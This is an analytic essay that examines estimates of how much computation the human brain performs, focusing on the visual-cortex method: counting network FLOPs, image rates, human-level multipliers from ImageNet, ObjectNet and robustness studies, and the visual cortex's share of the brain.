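The energy limits come from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 standard FLOP/s. The brain might not compute by erasing bits, so matching it could require more. Several experts were still confident that the true requirement is lower, and Carlsmith largely deferred to them. The communication estimates start from how fast the brain moves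 data and assume that its computing power is proportional to that speed, as is roughly true of computers.

The two methods based on the retina disagree, and the second is also hard to reconcile with the visual-cortex estimate. That method uses networks trained to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. One of these networks needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the output of 2,500 cells responding to an image 50 pixels square. EfficientNet-B2 uses half as much to classify ten much larger images every second. Carlsmith finds it plausible that image networks do some of what the retina does, such as finding edges, along with much that the retina does not do. If so, the retina models probably use more computation than the task requires, though he leaves open the possibility that they capture complexity that simpler models miss.

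He gives functional estimates little weight on the question of how much computation would be enough. He thinks a more relevant quantity for forecasting AI is how much the first human-built systems to match people will actually use, and he considers functional estimates especially relevant to that. They start from networks that engineers have built, and engineers will also build the future systems, whether or not those systems resemble a brain. The mechanistic method has less bearing on this question because it estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells, and nobody needs to build such a model to match what a person can do.

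### The overall estimate

Carlsmith's overall view is that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough. This is consistent with the visual-cortex scenarios, since 10^15 is the low end of the middle scenario, but he did not derive the figure from them. He relied mainly on the mechanistic arguments and on experts who found them reasonable.

In an appendix he gives probabilities for a narrower question. He asks how many FLOP/s it would take to run a model that does the brain's tasks and has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain. His best guesses are:

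- below 10^13: about 15%
- 10^13 to 10^15: about 30%
- 10^15 to 10^17: about 30%
- 10^17 to 10^21: about 20%
- above 10^21: about 5%

He puts the median at around 10^15. The first two lines add up to only 45% because they describe a model that has to include every neuron. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough for a program that only has to do the brain's tasks, since it can use methods that need less computation.

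The last two lines add up to a 25% chance that such a model would need more than 10^17 FLOP/s, so Carlsmith was still far from certain after the check against V1. One reason is a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a large network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. Multiplying that network's computation by 10^11 neurons gives about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this result little weight on its own, because the network had to predict individual spikes very precisely and a smaller one might be enough, but he thinks it could point to complexity that his budgets leave out.

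Some of the people he consulted were less willing to settle on a range. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording* (2019), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording considers the possibility that each neuron is equivalent to a three-layer neural network that trains itself. If so, the brain would perform about 10^20 multiplications a second. He says that estimates from different approaches differ by something like ten orders of magnitude, and that it is unclear where between them the brain lies.

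## The cost of running an image classifier at human speed

Drexler and Carlsmith both estimate that recognising images at human speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. This figure, W = F × r, is uncertain even though anyone can count a network's operations and psychologists have timed people looking at pictures. The way one counts an addition and the kind of viewing one assumes each change W by a factor of about two. The choice of network can change it by a factor of more than ten, and the choice of task by a factor of several hundred.

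### Counting one layer

A count of a convolutional layer's operations has to include the bias, a constant that the computer usually adds to each sum of products. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), a paper on making networks cheaper to run, gives a formula for the total. In slightly different letters, it is:

**FLOPs = 2 × P × (C × D² + 1) × N**

- P is the number of positions at which the computer applies each filter.
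- C is the number of grids coming in from the layer before.
- D is the width of the filter.
- N is the number of filters.
- The 1 stands for the bias, and the 2 covers one multiplication and one addition for each weight.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) introduced the ResNet family of networks. One ResNet layer has 64 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, which slide over 64 incoming grids of 56 by 56 numbers. P is 56 × 56 = 3,136, so the layer produces 64 × 3,136, or about 200,000, numbers. Each takes 64 × 9 = 576 multiplications and about as many additions. The layer therefore performs about 116 million multiplications, and the formula gives about 232 million FLOPs.

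The formula leaves out the activation function, a simple operation that the network applies to each result before passing it on. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) counts each of these operations as five FLOPs, but warns that all such counts are rough because the true number depends on the software and hardware. In this layer, activations add only one million FLOPs to the formula's 232 million.

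### Whether to double the figure of 10^9

The factor of 2 matters much more, because many researchers leave it out. They count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, the multiply-add, and report the number of multiply-adds as "FLOPs". Anyone comparing networks from different papers has to check which convention each paper follows. *AutoPruner* (2018), another paper on networks that need less computation, recalculated the figures for competing methods for this reason.

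Kaiming He and colleagues state that they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. The figure they publish for their 34-layer network, 3.6 billion FLOPs, matches the total number of multiplications in its layers, calculated as above. Counting the additions separately would have given 7.3 billion.

Carlsmith's figure of 10^9 FLOPs for EfficientNet-B2 matches the "1.0B" that Tan and Le (2019) give in *EfficientNet*. They don't define FLOPs, but list ResNet-152 at 11 billion, and He and colleagues give 11.3 billion multiply-adds for the same network. Tan, Pang and Le (2019) confirm in a footnote to *EfficientDet* that FLOPs means multiply-adds there and in the ResNet and EfficientNet papers.

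Carlsmith defines a FLOP as one addition or one multiplication, so EfficientNet-B2 needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOPs per image, and his figure should be doubled. Chipmakers also count the two operations separately when they rate their processors, so the doubled figure is the right one to compare with a V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimates based on this figure double too, and the middle scenario becomes 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The correction is small for a range that already spans a factor of ten, but it is definite, unlike most of the uncertainty in the calculation.

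### Networks that score about the same

The choice of network makes a bigger difference. All the networks in this table come within about a percentage point of the human annotator's 94.9% accuracy, and Tan and Le report each network's accuracy and multiply-adds. The last column uses the middle scenario's other inputs: ten images a second, a human-level multiplier of 100, and 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain.

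| Network | Top-five accuracy | Multiply-adds per image | FLOPs per image | Whole-brain figure (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 93.8% | 11 billion | 2.2 × 10^10 | 2.2 × 10^16 – 2.2 × 10^17 |
| Inception-v3 | 94.4% | 5.7 billion | 1.1 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^16 – 1.1 × 10^17 |
| Inception-v4 | 95.0% | 13 billion | 2.6 × 10^10 | 2.6 × 10^16 – 2.6 × 10^17 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 94.4% | 0.7 billion | 1.4 × 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^15 – 1.4 × 10^16 |
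| EfficientNet-B2 | 94.9% | 1.0 billion | 2.0 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^15 – 2 × 10^16 |

Inception-v4 gives an estimate for the brain 13 times as high as EfficientNet-B2 does, though the two networks are almost equally accurate. The table probably overstates how much the choice of starting network matters for Carlsmith's middle scenario. His multiplier of 100 comes from the larger network BiT-L, which needs only about nine times as much computation as ResNet-152. Starting from ResNet-152 and scaling up to BiT-L would therefore take a multiplier of about nine and give the same W.

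Drexler applies no multiplier that could absorb the difference, so his result scales directly with the computation the network needs. His 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second implies 10^9 FLOPs per image. Inception-v3 needs 11 times as many, which would raise his whole-brain figure from 10^13 to about 10^14 FLOP/s and lower his ratio from 100 to about 10. He settled on a ratio of 10, so his conclusion would still hold, but with no margin. The original Inception was smaller, with 6.8 million weights to v3's 24 million, so his figure may be more accurate for that version.

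The human score is also uncertain. Because it is based on only 1,500 photographs, chance alone could shift the annotator's 94.9% by about a percentage point either way. EfficientNet models with accuracies in that range use from about 0.5 billion to 3 billion multiply-adds. At this level, small gains in accuracy require much more computation. EfficientNet-B7 reaches 97.0%, two points above B2, but uses 37 times the computation.

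W falls as networks become more efficient, even though the brain stays the same. With the same multiplier and the same share of the brain, an estimate made with ResNet-152 in 2016 would have been 11 times higher than one made with EfficientNet-B2 in 2019. This is not a problem for estimating how much computation would be enough, but it makes W a poor measure of the brain itself, because W partly reflects how good engineers have become at one benchmark. Scaling up from B2 also assumes that engineers could make similar reductions in computation for everything else the brain does.

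Tan and Le kept B2's FLOP count low with an automated search that scored each candidate design on its accuracy and FLOPs. A design with twice the FLOPs had to be about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, to get the same score. They used FLOPs rather than running speed because they weren't targeting particular hardware. But speed doesn't rise in proportion as FLOPs fall. EfficientNet-B1 needs 16 times fewer operations than ResNet-152 but ran only 5.7 times faster on one processor core. A machine may therefore need more computing power than F × r suggests, even for the classifier alone.

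### Multiplications by zero

In many networks, including ResNets, the activation function replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer multiplies those zeros by its weights, which adds nothing to the totals. Ordinary chips do these multiplications anyway, and the published counts include them.

Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If he had counted every synapse at every time step, as engineers do for the connections in an artificial network, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and time steps of a millisecond would have given 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second, at least a thousand times as many as he counted.

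The visual-cortex estimate therefore includes idle connections that the mechanistic estimate omits, so a consistent comparison would also skip the zeros in the network. If Cerebras is right that 50 to 98% of multiplications are wasted, skipping them would reduce ResNet-152 from 2.2 × 10^10 FLOPs per image to between 4 × 10^8 and 10^10, a range that includes B2's count.

B2 probably would not get the same reduction. Tan and Le used SiLU, an activation function that turns most negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of zeros, so few of B2's multiplications are by exactly zero. Applying another kind of network's reduction to B2 would make W too low. For someone buying hardware, the full count is the right one for any chip that cannot skip zeros.

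Engineers can also prune a trained network by deleting the weights or filters that contribute least to its accuracy. Deleting some filters saves much more computation than deleting others. In VGG16, an older image network, a filter in the second layer uses about 58 million FLOPs per image, while one in the last convolutional layers uses 1.8 million. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* describes a method that favours deleting filters that use more FLOPs.

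Pruning makes the network's count more comparable to the brain's, because a count of synapses already omits connections that don't exist, but it is less clear how much pruning would reduce the count here. Carlsmith cites a compression tool, Learn2Compress, that produced a network 22 times smaller than Inception-v3, but the network's accuracy fell by 4.6 to 7%, too much for a network that is supposed to match a person. B2 probably has less left to remove, because its designers had already slimmed it down.

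### Where ten images a second comes from

Psychologists measure how fast people recognise pictures by showing them in quick succession, with each picture replacing the one before. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* summarises two of these experiments. In the first, Mary Potter described a scene before showing the pictures. People detected the described scene more often than chance would allow even when each picture lasted 113 milliseconds, or about nine pictures a second. In a later experiment, Hagmann and Potter showed six pictures and named the target only afterwards. People still did better than chance with exposures below 80 milliseconds, unless the pictures were so blurred that only their coarse layout remained.

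Ten images a second is a reasonable summary of results like these, but the tests are much easier than ImageNet. A participant typically has to say whether one named thing appeared, while a classifier has to choose among a thousand labels for every picture. Beating chance is also a low standard. In *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, 36 people looked for a target, such as flowers, among six photographs shown for as little as 13 milliseconds each, or 77 a second. Setting r to 77 would be a mistake, because spotting one target doesn't require recognising the other pictures.

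The time the brain takes to recognise a single picture is a different quantity, though a similar one. According to *Attention in natural scenes*, scalp recordings show whether a picture contains a target, such as an animal, from about 120 milliseconds after it appears, and people can move their eyes towards a target just as soon. Neurons in IT begin to respond after roughly 100 milliseconds, and *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* reports that researchers can identify an object from those first responses.

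The visual system can apparently start on one picture before finishing another, so a delay of 100 milliseconds does not necessarily limit people to ten images a second. When people see two pictures at once, the category of each shows up in the recordings after about 150 milliseconds, the same as for one picture. The areas work like an assembly line, in which V1 can process a new picture while IT is still processing the last one.

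### Ordinary viewing and difficult pictures

People usually look around a scene rather than at a stream of unrelated photographs. Cadieu and colleagues say the eyes typically move once every 200 to 250 milliseconds. Between movements, the eyes rest on one spot long enough for people to recognise the objects there. For continuous vision, then, r should be about 4 or 5.

Using the slower rate of five images a second roughly cancels the correction for multiply-adds. At 2 × 10^9 FLOPs per image, EfficientNet-B2 then needs 10^10 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's figure. If r is instead the faster rate of a rapid sequence, the matched fraction has to describe the same situation, so it should be the share of the visual cortex's capacity that people use while watching such a sequence. That share could well be larger than in ordinary viewing.

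Taking five images a second also assumes that the brain does the equivalent of one forward pass each time the eyes come to rest. This seems close to right for easy pictures. *Beyond core object recognition* cites several kinds of evidence that the brain recognizes an object in plain view mostly through one sweep of signals from V1 to IT, even if the object's position or angle varies. Partly hidden objects seem to need recurrent processing as well, in which signals travel back from later areas to earlier ones and around within each area.

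The ventral stream has the wiring for recurrent processing throughout. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, there is at least one recurrent connection for every feedforward one. Feedback can reach the area below in as little as 10 milliseconds, which leaves time for several rounds before the eyes move again. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* reports that neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex keep changing their responses to a still picture, which a single feedforward pass would not explain.

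Experiments on people support the same conclusion. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports that information about a picture's category peaked later in the brain when people saw the picture for less time. The researchers concluded that recurrent activity made up for the weaker signal. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* describes recordings of electrical activity from 31 people and brain scans of 27. Recurrent activity changed the signals first in early visual cortex and then in a later area that responds to objects, where it shifted them towards more complex features.

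If a network had to repeat its forward pass to do the same work, each repetition would take another F. Two passes each time the eyes rest on a point would bring the total back to between 8 and 10 a second, so Carlsmith's rate of ten can also represent five images with one extra round of processing each. The extra round may not belong in the calculation, though, because a classifier has many more layers than the ventral stream has areas, and some of those layers may do in sequence what the brain does by reusing the same tissue. Five a second is the better starting point, with ten as an allowance for difficult pictures. If an estimate uses ten, including that difficulty in the human-level multiplier as well would count it twice.

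### Finding objects as well as naming them

Object detectors, which name each object and draw a box around it, come closer than classifiers to what people do when they look at a room. Carlsmith's example, EfficientDet-D7, needs 325 billion multiply-adds per image, or 6.5 × 10^11 FLOPs, about 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Using this count with the middle scenario's other inputs raises the whole-brain estimate to between 6.5 × 10^17 and 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

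Most of the increase seems to come from larger pictures and a larger network, not from locating objects. Tan and colleagues' smallest detector, D0, uses EfficientNet-B0, a classifier that needs 0.39 billion multiply-adds for a picture 224 pixels square. D0 takes pictures 512 pixels square, which have 5.2 times as many pixels, so the classifier alone should need about 2 billion. The whole detector needs 2.5 billion, so finding the objects and drawing the boxes adds only about a quarter. Their D7 detector uses a much larger classifier, B6, on pictures 1,536 pixels square, which have 47 times as many pixels as a typical ImageNet input.

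Whether a detector should replace B2 in the calculation, and which one, depends on how well people do the same task. Tan and colleagues score their detectors on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, using average precision, which is higher when a detector finds the right objects and places its boxes accurately. D0 scores 34.6 out of 100, and D7 scores 53.7 but uses 130 times the computation. Much of the difficulty comes from placing the boxes precisely. D7 scores 72.4 when a box has to overlap the correct one by half, and 58.4 when it has to overlap by three quarters. A person reaching for a cup needs to know where it is, but probably doesn't need the exact corners of a rectangle around it.

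The other inputs would have to change with the network. D7 takes in about 7 million values per picture, more than the million fibres of the optic nerve, so the human-level multiplier should no longer allow for the eye's finer resolution. The image rate should probably fall as well. People do worse at rapid recognition when a picture is cluttered with several objects, and the eye sees sharply only near the centre of gaze, so people need several eye movements to take in a whole scene. If that takes a second, and if D7 locates objects as well as a person does, r and k are both 1. Assuming the same share of the brain, W is then 6.5 × 10^14 to 6.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about a third of the figure for B2.

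## How much larger a network must be to match human recognition

EfficientNet-B2 matches one person's score on one test. The human-level multiplier, k, is meant to account for everything about human recognition that the test didn't measure. Drexler set k to 1, while Carlsmith used 10, 100 and 1,000 and acknowledged that he made these numbers up. Researchers have since tested people and much larger networks on the same difficult pictures, so there is now some evidence of how much the extra computation improves recognition.

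### The human score on ImageNet

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the scores of two human annotators. Few people can keep a thousand labels in mind, so the first annotator practised on 500 images before labelling 1,500 others. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) describes the interface, which showed each label beside 13 example photographs. The first annotator's five guesses missed the correct label on 5.1% of the images, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet. The second annotator practised on only 100 images and missed it on 12.0% of 258, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same photographs, so "human level" on ImageNet means the level of one well-practised person.

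That person and GoogLeNet often made different mistakes. Both failed on 30 of the 1,500 images, GoogLeNet alone failed on about 72, and the person alone failed on about 46. Many of the human errors came from fine distinctions, such as those between the 120 breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category was on the list. These errors mostly reflect gaps in knowledge, and a person who studied the list for longer would presumably make fewer of them.

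Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated that an "optimistic" human annotator had an error of 2.4% on 204 images, about half GoogLeNet's 4.9%. If the same ratio held on the full test set, the human error would be about 3.3%. EfficientNet-B7 has a lower error, 3.0%, but uses 37 times as much computation as B2. By this stricter standard, k could be as high as 37, even for ImageNet images alone.

The labels limit how much we can conclude from such small differences, because much of the remaining error at this level is disagreement about what to call the picture. For nearly 40% of the images in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), ResNet-101 had a top-five error of 6.44% against the official labels, but only 1.94% when crowd workers judged its answers.

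The network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* was apparently the first to beat the human error rate, with an error of 4.94%, though the paper says this does not make machines better than people at recognising objects in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error in the 2017 competition as 2.25%, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

### Gaps that the ImageNet score did not show

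ObjectNet, a set of pictures of ordinary objects that Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, gave the clearest sign that ImageNet scores overstated the networks' ability. The researchers deliberately avoided the regularities in most photo collections, such as the usual background or viewing angle. Networks scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on other tests, and extra training on its pictures helped only a little. People have no comparable trouble recognising a chair lying on its side on a bed.

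Networks had a similar weakness with distorted pictures. In a 2018 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues showed people photographs for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing, and compared their answers with those of several networks. The networks were more accurate on undistorted pictures by over five percentage points, but people were generally more accurate on distorted ones.

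Networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker changes slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network misclassify them. Networks also misclassify some unaltered photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 of these.

Recognising as many categories as people do would probably take little extra computation. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and people can plausibly recognise more than 10,000. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 30,000, which its originator considered generous. A classifier's final stage multiplies a list of numbers describing the picture by one set of weights per label. B2's list has about 1,400 numbers, so 30,000 labels would take about 42 million multiply-adds, or 4% of B2's total. Telling so many categories apart may also require a richer description, and therefore a larger network, but Carlsmith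 notes that the categories may all draw on similar low-level features.

It is also unclear what should count as a category. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020), Storrs, who studies vision using neural networks, calls the question of how many categories people know "sort of impossible". Someone who sees a chair also notices many things that distinguish it from other chairs. As a very rough approach, she suggests taking the common nouns and allowing 100 or 1,000 recognisable examples of each. With 30,000 nouns and 100 examples of each, B2's final stage would need about 4 billion multiply-adds, four times as many as the rest of the network.

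The effect of resolution is easier to calculate. The retina has a million output fibres, about seven times the 150,000 values in a typical network's input. A convolutional network's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so a network with a million inputs would need about seven times as much computation.

### How Carlsmith arrived at 10, 100 and 1,000

Carlsmith rounded the resolution ratio up to 10. His 100 is the ratio of BiT-L's computation to B2's, and he multiplied that by a guessed factor of 10 to get his 1,000. He chose BiT-L, which Kolesnikov and colleagues published in 2020, because it raised the best top-five accuracy on ObjectNet by about 25 points, to 80%.

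If resolution and generalisation are treated as separate problems, multiplying 10 by 100 also gives 1,000. This would be too high if larger networks already take in larger pictures as part of their improvement, as most do.

BiT-L's improvement may also not be due to its size alone. Its developers trained it on about 300 million images, while the ImageNet competition supplied about 1.2 million. If the additional images caused most of the improvement, a smaller network with the same training might have done nearly as well, and k would be lower than 100. The multiplier covers only the computation needed to run the finished network, so better training data can lower k without adding to the estimate for the brain.

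### What larger networks achieved after 2020

The networks in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) are a good test of the middle value because they come in three sizes and share most of their training. They are vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches and apply nearly all of their weights to each patch, so the number of multiply-adds is roughly the number of weights times the number of patches. The largest network has 1.88 billion weights and divides a picture 448 pixels wide into 1,024 patches, each 14 pixels wide. It therefore needs about 1.9 × 10^12 multiply-adds per picture.

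The table compares the three networks with B2, which needs 10^9 multiply-adds. The compute figures are estimates made in this way, and the accuracies are for each network's single best guess.

| Network | Weights | Picture width (pixels) | Computation relative to B2 | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 categories shared with ImageNet | ObjectNet, all 313 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (B) | 0.09 billion | 224 | 18 times | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
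| Medium (L) | 0.32 billion | 336 | 180 times | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| Large (G) | 1.88 billion | 448 | 1,900 times | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

The medium and large networks do slightly better on ObjectNet's shared categories than on ImageNet, so the drop of 40 to 45 points has disappeared. The comparison favors them a little, because picking from 113 categories is easier than from 1,000. The networks were not trained on either test. They match each picture to the written label that fits it best, so they can work with any list of categories.

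The medium network uses about ten times as much computation as the small one and scores 13 points higher on the shared categories. The large network uses about ten times as much as the medium one but scores only 3.5 points higher. Scores on the photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected follow the same pattern, at 62.4%, 89.0% and 92.6%. Most of the gain from size on unfamiliar photographs therefore seems to be reached by about 200 times B2's computation. If people can name almost everything in ObjectNet, even the large network is still about ten points behind them, though part of that gap may again be disagreement over labels.

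These figures already include part of the resolution gap. A picture 448 pixels wide has about 600,000 values, more than half the number of fibres in the optic nerve. Multiplying the large network's computation by 10 to account for resolution would count most of the difference twice.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compares networks with people on a broad range of distorted pictures, using 85,120 responses from 90 people. The best networks beat people on most of them. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares newer networks on the same tests. People see each picture for 200 milliseconds, choose among 16 broad categories, and average 72% correct. A vision transformer called ViT-H/14, which needs roughly 150 times as much computation as B2,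 gets 78%. ViT-22B, which needs about a hundred times as much computation as ViT-H/14, gets 80%.

These scores could be misleading if the networks had already seen such distortions in training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note that the web images used to train recent networks contain plenty of blur, noise and compression damage. They therefore invented six distortions that should be rare online, including breaking a picture into bent vertical lines and rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. Nineteen people gave 11,400 responses, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image and a bonus for doing well. The best of the 58 networks tested roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and were far better on the other three, but people beat every network on the most severe version of the vertical lines.

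This is stronger evidence than the 200-millisecond tests, because 2.5 seconds gives the brain plenty of time for additional processing. But the result takes the best of 58 networks on each distortion, so it doesn't show that one network matches a person on all of them. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) also report in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people often outperform networks on heavily blurred pictures.

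Networks still make errors on different images than people do. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which is 1 if two observers make errors on exactly the same images and 0 if their errors overlap no more than chance would produce. In the tests used by Wolff and colleagues, two people typically score 0.43 with each other, while ViT-H/14 scores 0.28 with people and ViT-22B scores 0.26. Xu and colleagues found that vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, resemble people most consistently, but no network comes close to the agreement between people. Carlsmith requires a network only to perform as well as people, not to make the same mistakes, so this gap should not raise k, but it suggests that networks and people with equal scores can have different abilities.

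General-purpose vision-language models can do much more than sort pictures, but they need much more computation. Bolya and colleagues attach their encoder to a language model with 8 billion weights. The language model adds about 8 × 10^12 multiply-adds if it processes one item for each of the 1,024 patches, or about 2 × 10^12 if it merges every four patches into one. The whole system then needs roughly 4,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as B2 to process one picture. Much of that computation goes to language, so this ratio would be a poor estimate of k for recognition.

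It also does not remove every error. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that models now make fewer mistakes in recognising objects, but gives the example of a Gemini model that mistook a lamp for a second gun. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models correctly identified the colour of unusually coloured objects only around 30% of the time. The paper suggests that the models detect the colour but attach it to the wrong object, or that their expectations interfere. If so, these errors are not caused by too little computation in the early stages of vision.

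### Adversarial attacks and the case for a very large multiplier

Adversarial robustness is the only gap that could justify a k far above 1,000. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Networks classify almost 100% of the unaltered pictures correctly. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 to fool the network, the study's best network got 74%, a record at the time. The team estimated that people get about 90% on the attacked images.

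They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures, and fitted formulas for how robustness grows with both. According to the formulas, reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10^30 FLOPs of training, compared with a little over 10^21 for their best network. With good training pictures, it is most efficient to increase the size of the network and the number of pictures at about the same rate. A billionfold increase in training computation would then mean a network about 30,000 times as large, with a similar increase in the computation needed to run it.

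That would put k at 30,000 or more, but it extrapolates very far from networks all within a factor of about 50 of each other in size. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the field needs better methods, and their own work suggests these can save a lot of computation. They beat the previous record with 70% fewer FLOPs per image by choosing the size of the network and the training set more carefully.

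The comparison also favors people, because the attacker uses the network's own weights to find the most damaging changes, and nobody can do this to a person's brain. People label the same pictures, which were designed to fool the network. Even so, the attacks sometimes fool people, and about 10% of the images change so much that the original label no longer fits. A fair test would need attacks designed for each person, and people's accuracy on it might be much lower than 90%. So adversarial attacks are good evidence that networks work differently from brains, but weak evidence about how much computation human-level recognition takes.

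### Size or training data

Several of these results suggest that training matters more than size once a network uses a few hundred times B2's computation. The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who further trained a vision transformer on about 336,000 pictures with their six distortions. Its average accuracy across the distortions rose from 57% to 88%, with no change in its size or computation per image. The experiment tested whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information for recognition, and the network probably learned tricks that people don't use. Even so, it shows that the right examples can raise accuracy substantially without more computation.

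In ordinary training, too, a much larger network can score lower than a smaller one. EVA 18B+, a vision transformer with 17.5 billion weights, scores 83.6% on ObjectNet's shared categories. Bolya and colleagues' medium network scores 84.7% with pictures of the same size and one fifty-fifth as many weights. Part of its advantage comes from being trained to imitate their large network, which took extra computation during training but adds none when the medium network runs.

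Bolya and colleagues also measured the effect of changing the training method while holding the training data and total training computation fixed. Heavier variation in the crop, brightness and orientation of the training pictures added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. Larger training batches added 1.1 points to the average of six tests, most of them chosen for their difficulty. One of their other improvements, using larger pictures at the end of training, does increase the computation needed to run the network.

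Better data and training methods have not made up for a network's small size. The small network learned from the same 5.4 billion captioned pictures as the larger ones and was also trained to imitate the large network, but it remained 13 points behind the medium one on ObjectNet. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues found that enlarging the training set by a factor of 10 to 1,000 often made networks' errors more like people's but left a substantial gap.

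### The case for a multiplier near 1

Someone could argue that B2 needs no scaling up, because networks have been ahead of people on clear photographs for years. In the 2018 experiment, networks older than B2 beat people by more than five points on undistorted pictures. The 200-millisecond limit might seem unfair to people, but Carlsmith's rate of ten images a second allows an average of only 100 milliseconds per image, so accuracy after a glance is the relevant standard. Matching the ImageNet annotator, who could take far longer, is a stricter test.

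Resolution may not need a correction either. Wolff and colleagues shrank their test pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, then enlarged them before giving them to ViT-H/14. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 75%, still above the human 72%. Its errors also became more like people's, with error consistency rising from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the pictures instead raised error consistency to 0.37 and lowered accuracy to exactly the human level. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has only about 12,000 values, around an eightieth of the number of fibres in the optic nerve. The pictures in these tests covered just 3 degrees of the visual field, and the eye passes on little fine detail from something it sees so briefly. A factor of 10 for resolution therefore looks too high for naming one object at a glance.

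Human vision also has flaws. People experience illusions, have blind spots, and do not see sharply or in colour in the outer part of the visual field. Storrs says that much of the apparent richness of human vision is illusory, and that biological vision perhaps takes shortcuts too. Carlsmith grants that networks are better in some ways, such as identifying far more dog breeds than he can, but he finds the human advantages more impressive overall.

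The case for a factor of 1 holds for clear, ordinary photographs. For unfamiliar ones, it holds only if better training alone could bring a network of B2's size up to human level. The small Perception Encoder, which already needs 18 times as much computation as B2, suggests that it could not. Some of that factor of 18 comes from the design rather than the difficulty of the task, because B2's designers worked hard to save computation and the Perception Encoder is a vision transformer, a less efficient kind of network. For the same reason, the 150 to 180 times needed by ViT-H/14 and the medium Perception Encoder probably overstates how much an efficient network would need.

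A k between about 10 and 200 fits these results best. Carlsmith's 100 is reasonable, though perhaps slightly high. Raising k to his 1,000 adds only a few points on the tests above. That value would be too low only if human-level recognition must include resistance to adversarial attacks and engineers find no better way to achieve it than making networks larger.

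## How large a share of the brain the visual cortex is

Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex makes up 1 to 10% of the brain, while Drexler puts it at about 20% but divides by 10% in his worked example. Much of the gap arises because Carlsmith counts neurons and Drexler uses volumes of cortex, and the cortex has about four-fifths of the brain's mass but only a fifth of its neurons. The rest comes from uncertainty about how many neurons the visual areas contain and where those areas end.

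The effect on the whole-brain figure is easy to see with the other inputs fixed. EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^10 FLOP/s at human speed. With Carlsmith's middle values, a human-level multiplier of 100 and a matched fraction of 1%, the formula reduces to:

**W = 10^14 ÷ s**

A share of 1% gives 10^16 FLOP/s, and a share of 20% gives 5 × 10^14.

### Counting the neurons in V1

Carlsmith doubted the 1995 estimate for human V1, which is based on about 140 million neurons in each hemisphere, according to the notes to his Open Philanthropy report. Chimpanzee brains are a third the size of human brains, yet counts of neurons in chimpanzee V1 were higher.

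Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, counted the V1 neurons of one 53-year-old chimpanzee. They cut V1 from the right hemisphere into 61 pieces and ground each into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei. One stain marked every nucleus and another marked most neurons. The team then estimated the total from small measured samples, which they counted by eye under a microscope and again with a flow cytometer, a machine that counts particles automatically. For the left hemisphere they used the traditional method of slicing the tissue thinly and counting neurons at sampled spots. The two counts of the right hemisphere gave 652 million and 665 million neurons, and the count of the left gave 695 million.

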